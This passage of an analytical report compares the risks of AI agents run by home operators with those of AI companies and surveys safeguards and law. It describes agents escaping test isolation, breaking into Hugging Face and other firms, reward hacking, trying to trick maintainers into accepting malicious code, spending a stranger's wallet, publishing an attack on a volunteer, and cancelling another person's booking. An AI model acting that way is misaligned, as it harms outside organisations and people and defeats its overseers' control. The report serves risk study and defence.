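The comparison with ChaosGPT is unfair in one respect, because no agent could have done what its operator asked. A smaller, realistic task from the same year makes a better comparison. Kinniment and colleagues told an agent to obtain a student's password, and it researched the wrong person. Models have improved enormously since then, as the replication test by Air and colleagues showed. Better models explain most of the change in what operators who intend harm can do with agents.

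Harnesses matter more in the careless cases. The basic loop has hardly changed since greshake's Alice in 2022, but OpenClaw added timers, memory files and a connection to the operator's phone. Without the scheduled jobs, somebody would have had to start each round for MJ Rathbun, and that person might have noticed the attack before it appeared. A harness isn't enough on its own, since Auto-GPT could also run unattended in 2023 but soon got stuck.

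There is little sign that operators have changed since 2023, when some were already giving agents destructive goals and others were running a model's commands without reading them. But there are many more operators now, and better agents give them less reason to watch. An operator has to stay at the keyboard if the agent gets stuck every ten minutes. MJ Rathbun's operator could keep messages to five to ten words because the agent usually managed without longer ones.

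## Whether individuals or AI companies pose the greater risk

Most people who run an agent at home will probably never do anyone serious harm with it. They cause concern as a group because there are so many of them. Each decides alone what to allow, often without watching what the agent then does, and nobody has to report a failure. But AI companies have stronger models, run far more agents and sometimes switch off safeguards for tests. In 2026, agents from four companies broke into other organisations' systems during such tests.

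### A small risk shared by many people

Suppose that each of n operators has the same yearly chance p of causing a serious incident, such as a break-in at a company, and that the operators' failures are independent. The chance that all of them avoid one is (1 - p)^n, so the chance of at least one incident is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n = 1 - (1 - 0.00001)^200,000 = 0.86
```

With 200,000 operators and a chance of one in 100,000 each, there is an 86% chance of at least one serious incident in a year, and the average is two. Any one of these operators could run an agent for a lifetime without trouble and reasonably conclude that it was safe. The numbers are only illustrative, and the result changes a lot with p:

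| Actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one incident | Average number of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 operators | 1 in 1,000,000 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 200,000 operators | 1 in 100,000 | 86% | 2 |
| 200,000 operators | 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 20 |
| 5 companies | 33% | 86% | 1.7 |

The last row gives the same 86% for five companies that each have a one-in-three chance of causing a serious incident. The formula shows that a crowd of mostly harmless people can be as likely to cause an incident as a few very risky companies. It doesn't show which group is worse, because it counts all serious incidents equally. If a company's incident did ten times as much damage as an individual's, the five companies would cause about eight times as much harm as the 200,000 operators.

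The figure of 200,000 is plausible, given scans that count the OpenClaw installations anyone on the internet can reach. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on 31 January 2026. Less than two weeks later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported more than six times as many. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, cites about 500,000 for late March, including more than 15,000 open to known attacks that let an outsider run commands.

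These scans may have used different methods, so the increase isn't necessarily all growth. They count installations, and one person can have several. They also miss operators who kept the gateway closed. Growth may since have slowed. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of new skills on ClawHub each month and the activity in OpenClaw's own code were both falling from their spring peaks by the end of the study period.

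There is almost no evidence about p. The gym case became public because Andrew Bird wrote about it, and a more embarrassed operator could have kept quiet. It's also unclear how many operators watch their agents.

### When one fault reaches many agents

The calculation assumes that operators' failures are independent. In practice, thousands of agents use the same few models, and many share a harness and skills. Switching to another harness doesn't necessarily help. Spira and colleagues note that ZeroClaw and NanoClaw also take skills from ClawHub. The most popular 10% of skills there account for 46.93% of all downloads, according to Xiong and Zhang, so a fault in one of these would reach many operators at once.

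Shared faults make incidents cluster. Suppose that nothing goes wrong in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a bad model update gives every operator a one in 10,000 chance of an incident. Each operator's average risk is still one in 100,000 a year, and the long-run average is still two incidents a year. But the chance of any incident in a given year falls from 86% to 10%, and a bad year would have about 20 incidents. Several quiet years would then be poor evidence that home agents are safe.

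The assumption would fail more completely if agents could infect one another. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that OpenAI's agents left each other instructions in a shared software store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Green thinks a worm would have what it needs if the separate test agents were people's personal agents and the store were email or WhatsApp. An incident started by one careless operator could then spread to thousands of others who had taken care.

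### Well-meaning people who judge differently

An operator can also cause harm after thinking carefully about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a situation in which any one of several people could take an action that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but they estimate the action's effects differently. If the action is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value is the one who takes it. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't.

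In the paper's mathematical model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and a person acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is -1, so the action is clearly harmful. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea, and the formula is the same as before:

```
1 person:     1 - 0.841     = 16%
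4 people:     1 - 0.841^4   = 50%
10 people:    1 - 0.841^10  = 82%
```

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. With 200,000 people, the chance that at least one of them acts would still be about 50% if the action's true value were -4.5, which almost everyone would recognise as terrible. That result assumes that errors follow a bell curve even at the extremes, which real errors may not, but it suggests that a widely shared opinion offers little protection when anyone can act alone.

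Suppose an enthusiast considers releasing an agent that finds insecure home routers and repairs them without asking the owners. Thousands of people could build one, and most would expect it to cut off some households' internet. If one optimist disagrees and releases it, that is an example of the unilateralist's curse. An operator who gives an agent broad permissions and forgets about it is simply negligent, because they never judged whether running it would serve the common good. MJ Rathbun's operator may have been both optimistic and negligent, having started the agent to help scientific software and then neglected to watch it. The curse probably explains few of the known cases, but it could matter more as agents make ambitious projects easier for one person to carry out.

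The same reasoning applies to companies. In the example, four actors are enough for a 50% chance, and at least that many companies are deciding whether to train or test a more dangerous model. They also have commercial reasons to go ahead, which the example leaves out.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more reluctant to act alone. In a version of their model, the best rule is to act only if the estimated value is above 0.54 when two people are able to act, and above 1 when four are. People could also vote, or follow existing laws and customs. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on combining DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. Hobbyists who don't know of one another can hardly make such an agreement. But each could imagine, without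 communicating, how a majority of the people able to take the action would vote.

The paper also discusses the objection that many people who acted alone have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. The paper concedes that history might not have gone better if people had always followed its advice, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against it. The paper answers the objection by suggesting that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have held back too many good initiatives. The objection has some force here, because the researchers who exposed OpenAI's agents on the German wiki didn't wait for a majority either.

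### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious of the company incidents began with a test of how well several OpenAI models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but in July 2026 they reached the internet, shared what they had found with each other, and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

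They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI's investigation identified several causes. Earlier training had rewarded the research model for some kinds of cheating. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents also rarely gave up. Many already had an answer that would have counted, but they continued for days because they had read about an extra check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. The break-in therefore didn't improve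 their scores.

OpenAI also ran the test without the protections its customers get and without its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand what this meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and on 21 July the company disclosed that its models were responsible. It paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

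### Break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review missed some runs, and staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR. According to Anthropic, a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

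Incidents at Meta and Google followed. This table summarises the disclosed break-ins:

| Company | Scale | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Dozens of Hugging Face servers and part of OpenAI's own network | Agents got round the isolation during a test with reduced safeguards | Limited private data taken, some training paused |
| Anthropic, January to July 2026 | Four incidents, seven runs, four models | An error left the test environment online | Credentials and customer records taken, and a malicious package run on 15 outside systems |
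| Meta, disclosed in August 2026 | One company | An error left the test environment online | A model exploited a flaw in the company's systems |
| Google, May 2026 | Three companies | An error left the test environment online | The model stopped after recognising that the companies were real |

The incidents in the last three rows share a cause because the same testing company, Irregular, built the exercises. Irregular confirmed to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that the same security issues lay behind the incidents at the different AI companies. A separate OpenAI incident also involved Irregular. These cases are much weaker evidence of widespread carelessness than four unrelated failures would be. They also show that a handful of large companies can fail together, just as 200,000 operators using the same popular skill could.

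The models had been told that they had no internet access and that their task was to break into a fictional company. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. By September, it thought this judgment was too generous. Claude Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that its surroundings were real, and edits that made this clearer barely changed its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

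A test can go wrong without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a July test. The institute also removed some of their safeguards. Willison quotes the institute's finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the worst instance, Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainers of a software project into accepting malicious code. The institute knows of no resulting harm. Because the institute is a government body, the risk seems to come from testing powerful models with safeguards off, whoever runs the test.

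Companies don't always tell the public promptly. Irregular notified the AI companies in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google hadn't thought public disclosure necessary. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a model found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June and used it to pay for something. OpenAI discovered this in September. A home operator might well have noticed a strange payment sooner, at least if the money was their own.

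### How much of this applies to a home agent

Home agents mostly lack the conditions behind these incidents. The companies had told their models to attack something, often for many hours, while Bird asked for a gym class. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI found that running models with ChatGPT's harness and standard instructions could make them over 100 times less likely to break into other infrastructure during the test.

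That last figure is less reassuring for people who use OpenClaw, because OpenClaw replaces the harness and instructions with its own. They still get the model's safety training and, unless they use an open-weight model, any checks the provider applies to requests.

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier expects the companies' lead in capability to disappear quickly. He argues that smaller open models with better harnesses can match the best closed ones, and that any remaining advantage is a few months. OpenAI also expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If they are right, a break-in that required a leading company's unreleased model in July could be within an enthusiast's reach in 2027.

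But companies also have more computing power than individuals. The agents that drove the Hugging Face breach used an extraordinary amount of it, and they could pool the work of many separate runs. A person with one graphics card could have the same model and still achieve far less. Limited computing power is less of an obstacle for criminals, who can steal accounts. The amateur who used stolen copies of Claude broke into at least 14 companies, twice the combined number of organisations for Meta, Google and Anthropic's first report. The models he used were already available to the public. Individuals have already caused harm on the scale of the companies' accidents, but in the documented cases on that scale, they did so deliberately.

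### The defence of open experiments

Some people think individuals' use of agents helps reduce the risk, because it exposes faults while the damage is still small. OpenClaw is the best example. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories (formal reports of flaws) between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, another 150 followed in under two weeks, and the remaining 247 arrived in March and April as more researchers joined. Because the code was public, they could look for flaws without anyone's permission.

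Bird's agent also exposed a flaw in the booking software, but one stranger lost their place on a waiting list as a result. A company that tests its agents only in private might never have tried that website.

Outsiders can also check companies' claims. Three of the researchers behind the wiki report found that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May, according to Willison. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and found activity by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from the July breach that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret," according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He has an interest in this view because his company's business depends on sharing models openly, but events of the past few months have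 mostly supported it.

These arguments support some open experiments much better than others. The researchers who exposed OpenAI's agents read public logs and page histories, and didn't need to leave an agent running unattended. Shapira and colleagues learned a lot from giving agents broad access because they kept and published records, and they used their own chat server for most of the work. An operator who never reads the transcript discovers nothing and still puts other people at risk. The 470 advisories also described software that people were already running at home, and an operator who didn't install the updates stayed vulnerable after each flaw became public.

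The damage isn't always small either. Scott Shambaugh didn't agree to take part in the experiment run by MJ Rathbun's operator, and a published attack on a named person can stay online for years. The case for open experiments is strongest when the operator bears most of the risk and tells others what went wrong.

### Whether ordinary security will contain the risk

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks less of this is new. He describes the OpenAI breach as mainly a failure of containment, and thinks the security practices of the past three decades still determine the outcome. The later cases partly support his view. Claude got into its victims' systems through basic weaknesses, including poor passwords. Google's model guessed a password in one case and used credentials from a public page in the other two. PyPI, the site where Claude published its malicious package, removed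 the package automatically after about an hour.

In that hour, however, the package ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything. OpenAI's agents also used several flaws that nobody had known about and so nobody could have patched. Ordinary security probably stops a large share of attempts, but agents make many more attempts than people do. According to Hugging Face's own analysis, which Willison summarises, the main difference from a human attacker is speed. Sophos sells security products, but its advice may still be right.

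Other people put more faith in institutions. After Meta's incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules for the most advanced models. Providers also already police some individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's team disrupted malicious operations in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. This oversight covers people who use hosted models and works best against repeated or obvious misuse. It works less well against a careless operator, whose agent may cause harm only once, in a session that otherwise looks like ordinary email use.

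Schneier considers most controls on access futile, because they apply nationally and models spread globally. He would rather give defenders the best AI. When Hugging Face was under attack, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to help analyse the intrusion, so its staff used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2. That is a good argument against blocking defenders, but it doesn't show that every control is futile, since OpenAI could have prevented the same attack by isolating its test properly.

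### How the two groups compare

On the evidence so far, the two groups differ as follows:

| | Individuals | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Public models, or open ones that are some months behind | The strongest models, including unreleased ones, sometimes without safeguards |
| Number | Probably hundreds of thousands of operators, mostly with few agents each | A handful of companies, each with a very large number of agents |
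| Oversight | Whatever the operator chooses, plus the provider's checks on hosted models | Security staff, full records and automatic monitors, with serious gaps |
| Disclosure | Rare and voluntary | More detailed, but often late or prompted by outsiders |
| Worst documented accidents | A published attack on a volunteer, deleted email, a cancelled booking | Break-ins at several organisations |
| Worst documented deliberate harm | Break-ins at 14 or more companies | No comparable case |

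The companies have caused the most serious accidents, and only they could cause one with a model nobody else has. They can also fix problems centrally. When OpenAI changes its test environment, the change covers every agent it runs there, while a warning to home operators reaches only the people who read it. Individuals are harder to see and correct, and they account for the worst deliberate harm in these cases. For the next few months, the companies look like the greater source of severe accidents, but that could change once people can run models as capable as July's at home.

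The comparison is biased, though, because companies keep transcripts and have staff to search them. Anthropic found its incidents by reading its records, while most home operators have never opened theirs. Some individuals may have had accidents that were just as serious and are still unknown.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The number of harmful incidents for a given amount of agent activity is unknown for both groups. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but those were mostly exercises in attacking computers, so the rate is of little use for judging agents that sort email. Researchers could ask home operators to donate their transcripts and search them the same way. This would probably give a good estimate of small failures, such as unwanted messages or deleted files.

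A study of volunteers wouldn't settle how likely rare disasters are. If 1,000 volunteers ran agents for a year without a serious incident, each volunteer's true yearly risk could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is 300 times the one in 100,000 used in the calculation. To rule out a risk above one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 300,000 incident-free years of use.

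Records from the victims would be more useful. Websites, hosting companies and software registries could report which intrusions came from AI agents and, where they can find out, who was running them. This would count companies and individuals the same way, without relying on either to report themselves. Wikimedia's search was a small version of this, but it focused on OpenAI's agents, so it can't be used to compare them with others.

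If open models are still four to eight months behind closed ones, they should match the model behind the July breach sometime between November 2026 and March 2027. Accidental break-ins by home agents in the following months would suggest that the companies were simply the first to have capable enough models. If none came to light even though victims were looking for them, the reduced safeguards and the huge number of cooperating agents would better explain the July breach.

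## Which safeguards reach agents run by individuals

Several parties share control of a home agent. The operator picks the machine and the permissions, the harness's developers pick the defaults, the model provider decides who can use the model, and website owners decide what a logged-in visitor can do. Governments can advise or penalise any of them. Several available measures protect the operator's own files but not the people his agent writes to.

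### What an operator can set up

| Measure | What it prevents | Protection for other people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machine and accounts | Loss of the operator's files and passwords | Almost none | Rent and time to set up |
| Limited credentials | Anything the credential doesn't permit | Good, if the agent can't send or publish | The agent can do less |
| Approval before consequential actions | Any action the operator refuses | Good, if he reads the requests | His attention |
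| Network allowlist, which blocks all sites not on a list | Contact with unlisted sites | None on the listed sites | He has to add each new site |
| Logs | Nothing directly | Some help in repairing the damage | Time to read them |
| Spending cap | Large bills and endless runs | Some, if the agent stops when the money runs out | Jobs may stop halfway |

The agent MJ Rathbun ran on a separate machine with its own accounts, but that didn't protect Scott Shambaugh. An allowlist wouldn't have protected him either, because it would have had to include GitHub for the agent's work and a web host for its blog.

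A limited credential could have helped. If the operator had let the agent write drafts but kept the blog's password, a person would have had the chance to read the post before it was published. The man on the train could likewise let the agent draft his email replies and send them himself. But not every mail service offers permission to draft without permission to send, and he would lose much of the convenience he installed the agent for. Sandboxes have a similar drawback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability.

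A spending cap mainly helps when an operator forgets about an agent. Suppose each heartbeat run costs 10 cents. At one run every half hour, the agent spends $4.80 a day, and $20 of prepaid credit lasts about four days. If the operator has to top up the credit by hand, a forgotten agent will stop within a week. The cap does little to prevent a single harmful act, since writing and publishing an attack on somebody may cost less than a dollar.

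Logs help only if someone reads them and the agent can't alter them. The operator can send copies to an account the agent has no key to. The logs would also be his best evidence if he ever had to show what he had asked the agent to do.

### How often people read what they approve

Approval looks like the most complete protection in the table because it could stop any harmful step, but the evidence on how well it works is discouraging, and that evidence is stronger than the evidence on any other measure.

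Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

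The published counts also show how much the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, only six more than the check alone. Testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

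Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own files. There is no sign in users' settings that people are more careful on their own laptops, though they may be. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the rule was often broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

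Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from who they were and what they were working on.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Some of those rejections were surely about taste, not safety, but people do seem to read requests that are rare and in plain language. An operator might therefore do better to require approval only for payments, deletions and messages to strangers. Andrew Bird could have judged "Cancel another member's booking?" much more easily than the technical request that cancelled it. But a model would probably have to write the question, and the agents in the Cornell tests often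 left unsafe behaviour out of their reports.

Approval also can't fully make up for a weak model. When Shan and colleagues added a layer of automatic rules and human approval to OpenClaw, the highest share of failed attacks among the models rose from 83% to 92%, but the lowest rose only from 17% to 19%.

### Safer defaults and screened skills

A safeguard that is on by default reaches even operators who never open the settings. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans, and it stopped charging those users for the extra text that auto mode's check processes. OpenClaw has a similar reviewer, but by default it still runs everything without asking.

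Auto mode has already stopped some overreach inside Anthropic. In one case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. The Cornell agents reacted to ordinary errors much as Claude did to the failed upload.

When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, the check missed 7% of them, even after Anthropic had improved it. The check also relies partly on somebody being there, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The new default doesn't override the settings of people who had already chosen a different one, including those who had turned the prompts off. Anthropic may ask some of them once whether they want to switch.

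Skills are harder to make safe by default, since strangers write them and ClawHub's scans may miss malicious ones. If people also reviewed the most popular tenth of skills by hand, they would cover nearly half of all downloads, but they would have to repeat the review at every update. The review also wouldn't help an agent that downloads a skill under an invented name.

### What providers can refuse or restrict

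A provider's refusals and account checks apply however the operator has configured the harness. They work poorly when a request looks ordinary, as most of the amateur intruder's requests did, and they can penalize the wrong person, as when OpenAI blocked the account of an agent that had read a safety test. They don't apply to open-weight models that people run on their own hardware.

Providers could also use their monitoring to help careless operators. Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions shows that monitoring can find unintended harm as well as misuse, at least in accounts that had agreed to share their data. A warning would be useful in such cases because the operator may not know that anything has happened. Finding these cases requires providers to read sessions more closely, which some customers would dislike.

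The best-known restriction on home agents was introduced to relieve strain on capacity rather than as a safeguard. From 4 April 2026, Anthropic no longer let customers use their Claude subscriptions with outside harnesses such as OpenClaw, although customers could still connect these tools by paying separately. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes Anthropic's email to customers: "These tools put an outsized strain on our systems." Anthropic's Boris Cherny also gave capacity as the reason, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). An agent can send thousands of requests a day, compared with perhaps a few hundred prompts from a person.

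In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers could use outside harnesses again, but with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports angry replies from customers who said they were moving to OpenAI's Codex. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, Anthropic paused the switch to a separate credit on 15 June, leaving outside apps to draw on the ordinary subscription limits.

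Pricing can affect safety unintentionally. An operator on a flat subscription saves nothing by switching off an agent he no longer needs, whereas separate charges would remind him each month that it is still running. But higher prices push people towards cheaper models, which may be easier for strangers to control, or towards open-weight models that no provider can monitor. It is unclear which effect would be larger. Anthropic's plans imply that it can distinguish outside harnesses well enough to bill for them, so it could presumably also apply stricter safety checks to them.

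### What websites can check

The gym's booking system could have prevented the harm to the other customer with one comparison:

```
if the booking belongs to the logged-in member: cancel it
otherwise: refuse
```

This check works whatever settings an operator has chosen. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advised developers of online services to scan their software for such vulnerabilities and check properly who is using it, and suggested AI as one way to do this. A small gym usually buys its booking software, so it can only ask the supplier to follow this advice.

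Limits on the rate of activity also impose little burden. In their busiest week on DseWiki, which people had almost stopped editing, OpenAI's agents averaged nearly 1,900 edits a day. A sitewide limit of 50 edits a day would have blocked more than 97% of those edits and inconvenienced hardly anyone. Someone would still have had to delete the rest, and a busy wiki couldn't set its limit so low.

A rule against unsupervised agents is weaker, because the site has to enforce it. Matplotlib, the charting library that Scott Shambaugh helps maintain, already required a person who understood any new code to take responsibility for it. Shambaugh closed MJ Rathbun's submission under that policy, and the agent attacked him for it. Considerate operators can learn from such rules what a project expects, but the rules don't stop an agent whose operator hasn't read them, and the agent may attack a volunteer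 who applies them.

### Official advice and Chinese workplace bans

Australia's ASD commented on the gym case on 11 August, one day after the first news report. It treated the removal of the other customer as an example of specification gaming, in which a system technically meets its goal through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention.

ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to review their actions, particularly where other people may be affected. The advice about low-risk tasks would not have helped Bird, because booking a gym class sounds low-risk. The advice about other people fits his case much better. But individuals don't have to follow it, and those who never read government websites won't see it. ASD has promised more guidance for individuals.

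The American effort is slower and mostly addresses companies. The US standards agency, NIST, launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February. It plans voluntary guidelines, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into how an agent can prove its identity. In late October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) was still setting out principles for the identity work. If that work succeeds, a website could ask an agent for reliable proof of who is responsible for it. An operator who wanted to stay anonymous would avoid such a system unless enough websites refused agents that lacked this proof.

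Also in October, the standards agency NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. They include securing the monitoring, keeping evidence, shutting down undesired activity and contacting the people affected. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although it may also apply to those who deploy them. Much of it would be good advice for a hobbyist. For example, it recommends shutting down undesired activity, which MJ Rathbun's operator took six days to do.

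China went further, but its restrictions applied mainly to workplaces. In early March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees could no longer install it on personal phones that used their employer's network, and that one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices did not impose a ban. These details come from anonymous sources.

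An employer can enforce such a ban because it controls the devices and the network. For everyone else, China relied on advice, much as Australia did. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines for OpenClaw, and that the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance. A bank clerk could apparently have kept an agent on his own laptop and internet connection.

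### American AI safety laws and the home operator

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and none of them gives an ordinary operator any duties. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", people or companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. A graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need about 32,000 years for that:

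```
10^26 operations / 10^14 per second = 10^12 seconds = about 32,000 years
```

Someone who downloads a large model and adjusts it at home doesn't seem to qualify either, because under the law, qualifying depends on how much computing power that person has used or intends to use.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same threshold. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that only the state can enforce it, so a victim can't sue under it. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* confirms that the RAISE Act doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses nearly the same definitions in the version lawmakers considered before it was signed. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence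 Safety Measures Act*, the Illinois act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028.

These laws also address much larger disasters than anything a home agent is known to have caused. They set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Members of the public in California and Illinois can report critical safety incidents, but an attack on a blog or a lost place in a gym class wouldn't qualify.

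Laws about developers may still help people indirectly. California requires developers to publish the restrictions on a new model's use and to give the public a way to contact them. Someone harmed by another person's agent could then complain to the developer, if they could find out which model the agent ran on. According to the law's introductory findings, models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day need further legislation. By then, people may be running such models at home, and a law about developers would not affect how they use them.

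### When an operator is liable for what his agent did

Operators have duties under ordinary law. In a negligence case, the person harmed generally must show that the operator owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of damage. An operator might reply that they did nothing and the agent acted by itself.

California barred that reply in 2026 through *AB 316*. The act created *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers operators, who plainly use AI, as well as harness developers and providers. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Courts might well have rejected the defence anyway. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia dismissed Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible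 for its own wrong advice to a passenger.

Under AB 316, operators can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable, that something else caused it, or that others were partly at fault, so they aren't liable for everything their agents do. Suppose an agent wrecks a gym's booking records, and a California court puts the damage at $10,000 and finds the gym 40% responsible because its software lacked a basic check. A negligent operator would then owe $6,000. The foreseeability argument should weaken over time, because each publicised incident and official warning makes such harm harder to call unforeseeable.

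Negligence law is much less useful for small harms. Courts rarely award damages for disappointment or minor inconvenience, so the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list probably has no claim worth pursuing.

Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation, but generally not insults or opinions. In the United States, a private person usually has to show at least that the publisher was negligent about the truth. Letting an agent publish posts about named people without reading them could well be negligent. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. An operator who never read the post can hardly have doubted it, so not reading it could protect them. English law is stricter on publishers because the claimant generally doesn't have to prove fault, though they do have to show serious harm to their reputation.

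Guilt under computer-misuse laws mostly depends on what a person intended or knew. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access without authorisation, and the British Computer Misuse Act requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised. If an agent given a harmless task breaks into a system while its operator is asleep, the operator would probably lack the necessary intent. If the agent tells him in the morning how it got in and he instructs it to continue, he can no longer use that excuse. AB 316 doesn't change this, because it concerns civil claims for harm, not criminal charges.

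The law therefore deals best with operators who intend harm and can be identified. Someone harmed by an operator's carelessness must first find the operator, then prove what the operator asked the agent to do, usually from logs that only the operator has. Shambaugh knew the agent's name, its blog and every post it had written, but he learned about the operator only because the operator chose to send him an anonymous message.
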